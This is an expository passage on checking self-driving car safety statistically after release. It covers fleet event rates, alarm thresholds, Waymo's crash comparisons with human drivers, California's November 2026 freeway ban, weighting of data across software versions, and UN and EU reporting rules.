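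When a defect recurs, the company also knows where people are likely to be injured, which the average does not show. Suppose simulations predict that 3 of version B's 14 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists will happen at one tram stop, where the car does not expect people to step out from behind a tram. If the fleet passes the stop 60,000 times and each pass covers 100 m, it drives 6,000 km there, and the injury rate at the stop is about 800 times the fleet's average. Correcting the fault would reduce total injuries by only 5%, so a developer who looked only at the total might postpone the work. But the second condition in ISO 21448 requires the company to fix the fault or avoid the stop before release.

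Separate rates for each group and each known scenario therefore deal with much of the criticism, and rules about conduct have to cover the rest. Favarò and colleagues similarly argue that a developer needs both overall statistics and assessments of individual events.

Using separate rates requires more testing. To show with 95% confidence that the robotaxi injures no more people than human drivers do in this example, the company would have to drive 3 million km without an injury. To show the same for pedestrians and cyclists alone, it would have to drive 15 million km without injuring any. Each added limit also makes a good car more likely to fail at least one test. If a car has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 59% chance of passing all five.

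## Checking the estimate after deployment

The developer estimates how often the car will err before release, without knowing on which roads and in what weather customers will drive. Fleet data can test that estimate quickly. A thousand cars that each drive 1,000 km a month cover the 300,000 km of the event-free test in nine days.

Car A from the previous section went on sale after one unjustified braking in 600,000 km, with an upper bound of 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ per km against a limit of 10⁻⁵. To update the estimate, the developer adds the fleet's events and distance to the test totals. If the fleet records eight events in its first million kilometres, the total is nine in 1.6 million km. The estimate is then 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ and the upper bound 9.8 × 10⁻⁶, so the car still passes. One more event would raise the bound to 1.06 × 10⁻⁵, above the limit. Combining the records makes sense only if the fleet runs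 the tested software and the test routes resembled those customers drive. Otherwise, the fleet's record alone gives the better estimate.

### Which events a fleet can count

A car can log every time it brakes hard, but someone has to decide whether there was a reason to brake. Salako and Muhammad describe a log that would allow this: each decision, the software version, the sensor data needed to judge the decision later, and tags for the driving conditions. As a precedent, they cite the Safety Pilot, an American field trial of connected cars that recorded vehicle and sensor data ten times a second, with synchronised video. Analysts used the recordings to tell valid alerts from false and missed ones.

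False alarms are much easier to find than missed objects because they can cause hard braking. If a fleet brakes hard once per 1,000 km, a million kilometres produce 1,000 clips, which a small team can watch. Missing a pedestrian who is waiting on the kerb causes no braking, so finding the miss could mean searching all the footage, which at 50 km/h is 20,000 hours. Staff can instead review a random sample or search for moments when the sensors disagreed.

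Developers can also track precursors such as short following distances. GlobalAutoRegs summarises European Commission research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a study of human drivers. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883, meaning that a random crash looked more dangerous by this measure than a random stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. Most individual warnings would still be false because normal driving is so much more common than crashes, but a rise in the average danger by this measure could be a useful early sign.

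### An alarm rule

If the fleet drives a million kilometres a month, it will average ten unjustified brakings a month at the permitted rate and five at half that rate. For each alarm threshold, the table shows how often a fleet at half the permitted rate would trigger a false alarm, and how quickly a fleet at twice the permitted rate would trigger a real one.

| Events in a month that raise the alarm | False alarm in a given month | At least one false alarm in a year | Car at twice the limit caught in the first month |
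|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.8% | 57% | 99.8% |
| 12 | 0.5% | 6% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.007% | 0.1% | 84% |

Twelve events in a month is a reasonable threshold for an investigation, but a car exactly at the limit reaches it in only 30% of months, so detection can be slow. A larger fleet makes the two cases easier to distinguish. With 10 million km a month, an alarm at 75 events has a false-alarm rate below 0.1% and detects a car at the limit more than 99% of the time.

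The right response to the alarm is less obvious. After 12 events in a million kilometres, the 95% lower bound is 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ per kilometre and the upper bound is 1.9 × 10⁻⁵. The developer could not have released a car with this record, but proving that the car exceeds the limit takes 16 events. A regulator who waits for that proof reverses the burden of proof and leaves the public to bear the risk in the meantime. But withdrawing the function returns its users to manual driving, which may be more dangerous. A sensible compromise is to restrict the function after 12 events in the conditions where they cluster, and to fix it or withdraw it everywhere after 16.

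Counting events is unnecessary when a single one reveals a serious fault. If a car drives into a wheelchair user because the network does not recognise wheelchairs, the second condition in ISO 21448 applies immediately.

### Waymo's record on city streets

The largest public test of this kind is Waymo's, whose safety data page covers 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages and differences. The intervals were calculated with the Poisson model, assuming the human rate is known exactly.

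| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts in the same counties, for passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. It also counts crashed vehicles, rather than crashes, for both its fleet and human drivers. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's own record counts its crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the lower figure would make the fleet look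 almost twice as bad, relative to human drivers, as it is.

The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the benchmark. For injuries, Waymo raises the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction would be 74%, which is below the lower end of the interval. The mix of cities matters even more, since the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. There is no serious doubt that Waymo has an advantage, but its estimated size depends on these choices.

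The human average includes impaired drivers and old cars, so it may be too easy a benchmark. Waymo has no mileage data for careful drivers alone, but an insurance study that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo did include a comparison with newer cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

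The comparison leaves out some harm. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, as police records do for human drivers, so if a Waymo car swerves and two other cars collide, the crash is not counted. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* argues that blocked intersections and delayed emergency vehicles rarely appear in the federal data behind Waymo's statistics, citing a Waymo car that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Waymo's public figures omit improper stops, although its release criteria include them.

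Front-to-rear crashes are the most relevant to unjustified braking. Waymo had 88 with injuries, against 169 expected for human drivers, a reduction of only 48%. These crashes make up almost half of all its injury crashes. The table does not show whether the Waymo car was hit from behind or hit another vehicle, or whether it had a reason to brake, so nobody can derive an unjustified-braking rate from it.

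Cumulative figures also respond slowly to changes in the crash rate. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% in Waymo's updates at 170 million, 220 million (Waymo (2026)) and 271 million miles. If the injury-crash rate had doubled in the last 51 million miles, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to 79%, even though that quarter would have had about 69 injury crashes instead of 34. To notice such a change, a company has to look at each quarter separately.

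### What the distance shows about deaths

Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It recorded three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which it could not obtain the police report.

RAND's calculation uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause 3.0 deaths over Waymo's distance. The year hardly matters here, because a rate of 1.0 would give 2.7 deaths and a rate of 1.3 would give 3.5. The next table shows what Waymo could claim for each possible number of deaths.

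| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | Estimate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.86 |

Even with no deaths, the record would fall just short of the 275 million miles that RAND required. Three deaths would not show that the cars are worse than human drivers either, since a fleet with the human rate would have a 57% chance of three or more. The comparison is also rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles involved.

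If Waymo's true death rate is 80% below the human rate, the company has an 87% chance of passing a test that allows up to two deaths in 578 million miles. At about 50 million miles a quarter, it would drive the remaining miles in a year and a half. Waymo publishes its benchmarks in advance and waits to make a comparison until a calculation shows that the result could be conclusive. This makes it harder for the company to stop when the results happen to look favorable.

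There is indirect evidence in the meantime. The 95% reduction in serious crashes makes a high death rate unlikely, unless Waymo's serious crashes are much deadlier than those of human drivers. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these were crashes between human drivers, so the simulation could not include a kind of crash that only an automated car would cause.

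### The freeway suspension of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety". According to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the restriction covers both Waymo's commercial and driverless testing permits.

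Waymo said that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and that no car hit anything, and it called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". The company had already paused freeway rides in May over the same problem, filed a federal recall report in June on more than a dozen incursions into closed freeway work zones, and resumed service later in the year. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the department acted because the incursions continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. If incursions recur after a fix, that is good evidence that the fix did not remove the cause, even if they are rare per mile.

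The 82% reduction could not have revealed this hazard, because the comparison covers only surface streets. An injury rate for freeways would probably not have revealed it either. If one incursion in 100 injures someone, there is still an 86% chance that nobody has been hurt after 15 incursions. Incursions were the event to count, because each one had put workers on foot in danger and the company's logs contained them.

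The incursion rate should be calculated per closure the cars encounter, since most freeway miles contain no closures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one closure in 1,000 leads to an incursion, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent closures without an incursion. Three cars that respond the same way to the same cones on the same night count as one observation, whether they misread the cones or pass them correctly.

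Before it lifts the ban, the department wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The conditions, as Potter reports them, do not specify a rate that would count as reliable. Waymo extended the pause to its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. They can prevent an incursion while the company counts how often one would have happened.

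### When an old kilometre counts for new software

A successful fix creates a statistical problem of its own, because the fleet's record belongs to the old version. Suppose that version braked without cause ten times in 5 million km, and the new one has driven 100,000 km without an event. The upper bound depends on how much the old kilometres count:

- In full: 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ per km, a third of the limit.
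- At a tenth of their value: 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, still a pass.
- At a twentieth: 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, a fail.
- Not at all: 3 × 10⁻⁵, three times the limit.

The data don't determine how much weight old kilometres should get, so the developer needs an engineering argument. Old kilometres can count in full if the update cannot affect the event being measured. For example, a new rule for leaving parking bays does not change how the car brakes on the motorway if the developer has not changed the perception network or the motorway software. Retraining the network is different because it can change the response to any image, including images unrelated to the reason for retraining. Waymo pools all software releases in its public comparison, which is a reasonable way to measure the service's effect so far but provides weaker evidence about the latest version.

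Salako and Muhammad cite Bayesian methods that carry evidence over from one version to the next if the assessor can justify some confidence that the new version is no worse. Replaying recorded trips can supply part of that justification. Suppose the developer runs the new version on all 5 million km of logs, and it brakes without cause in four of the ten old cases and in three new places, seven events in all. The upper bound is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶, well below the limit. However, the replay does not prove that the new version is better. The new version removed six events and added three, and if each of those nine changes had been equally likely to go either way, a result at least this good would occur 25% of the time.

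A developer who replayed only the ten old events would have found six repairs but missed the three new faults. The usual limits of replay also apply, and the developers must not have used the logs for retraining.

The remaining uncertainty is a reason to introduce an update gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe confidence bootstrapping, a proposal by Bishop and colleagues in which each stage of safe operation supports a prediction for a limited distance ahead, and the fleet expands only within the limits of that prediction. In a simple version that uses the flat prior from the chapter on road tests, a fleet that has driven 300,000 km without an event has a 91% chance of driving another 30,000 km without one, but only a 50% chance of driving another 300,000 km without one.

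The company can also run both versions at once and assign cars to them at random, so that weather and traffic affect both equally. This comparison can take millions of kilometres. If the old version has 5 events in 1 million km and the new one has 10 in the same distance, there is a 15% chance that the new version would have at least 10 of the 15 events even if both had the same underlying event rate. With 20 and 40 events in 4 million km each, the corresponding chance falls below 1%.

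### When the roads change

The event rate can rise even if the software does not change. In the earlier example, doubling the share of driving in low sun was enough to push the car over its limit. An alarm in autumn may therefore result only from more driving in low sun. The developer can check by comparing the rate in each condition with its value at release. If those rates have not changed, the estimate for each condition was right and the forecast of the mix of conditions was wrong, but the car still exceeds its limit.

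New objects are harder to notice. Suppose a delivery company introduces vans with mirrored sides. The car meets one every 1,000 km and brakes without cause for one in 500 of them, which adds two events per million kilometres to the existing five. The alarm at 12 events would then take an average of 19 months to go off. An analyst who reads the event descriptions would see mirrored vans twice a month and could act long before that. If the vans became ten times as common, they alone would cause 20 events a month, twice the total limit.

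Expanding a service changes its driving conditions faster than time does. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison has appreciable snowfall, so neither its crash record nor its human benchmark applies to a snowy city. Waymo also lacks the data to adjust the benchmark for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. If its customers took more trips after midnight, its crash rate could rise while the benchmark stayed the same.

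### What manufacturers must report

The UN rules of June 2026 require manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences as part of their monitoring duty. Sidley notes that manufacturers must also use what they learn to refine their hazard analysis, so the safety case should change with the evidence. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* divides reportable events into critical and significant occurrences. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance has separate templates for short-term and periodic reports, and examples of driving outside the ODD were also being developed. Driving outside the ODD could include a car entering a closed work zone, which a rule limited to collisions would miss.

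The thresholds are still in dispute. In October 2026, before UN Regulation No. 185 had entered into force, the European Commission proposed objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence. According to a British paper listed on GlobalAutoRegs, the definition of a critical occurrence is logically inconsistent and the reporting provisions contain undefined units.

One criterion is delta-V, the change in a vehicle's speed during a collision. The choice of threshold greatly affects the count. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. A 1 mph threshold would exclude these collisions, which mostly caused dents and scratches. Delta-V does not work for collisions with pedestrians, because a two-tonne car that hits an 80 kg person at 30 km/h slows by only about 1 km/h. Authorities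 therefore need a separate rule for these collisions.

The European Commission's Regulation 2022/1426 distinguishes in-service monitoring from in-service reporting. Monitoring covers the data that the manufacturer collects or obtains from other sources, and reporting covers the data it passes on as evidence of safety. The authority can use fleet data to directly test the regulation's comparison with manually driven vehicles, but only if it receives the distance driven as well as the events. The regulation also provides for an identification number for software relevant to the approval. If distances and events were listed under each number, an authority could calculate an event rate for every approved version instead of one average for the fleet.

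In the United States, federal reporting covers crashes in which an ADS was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, so it does not cover a construction-zone incursion without a collision. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to renew the requirement for three years in a streamlined form. Waymo's public comparison depends on these reports. When an earlier revision removed postcodes from the reporting form in June 2025, they also disappeared from Waymo's public crash file and returned only with the reports filed after September.
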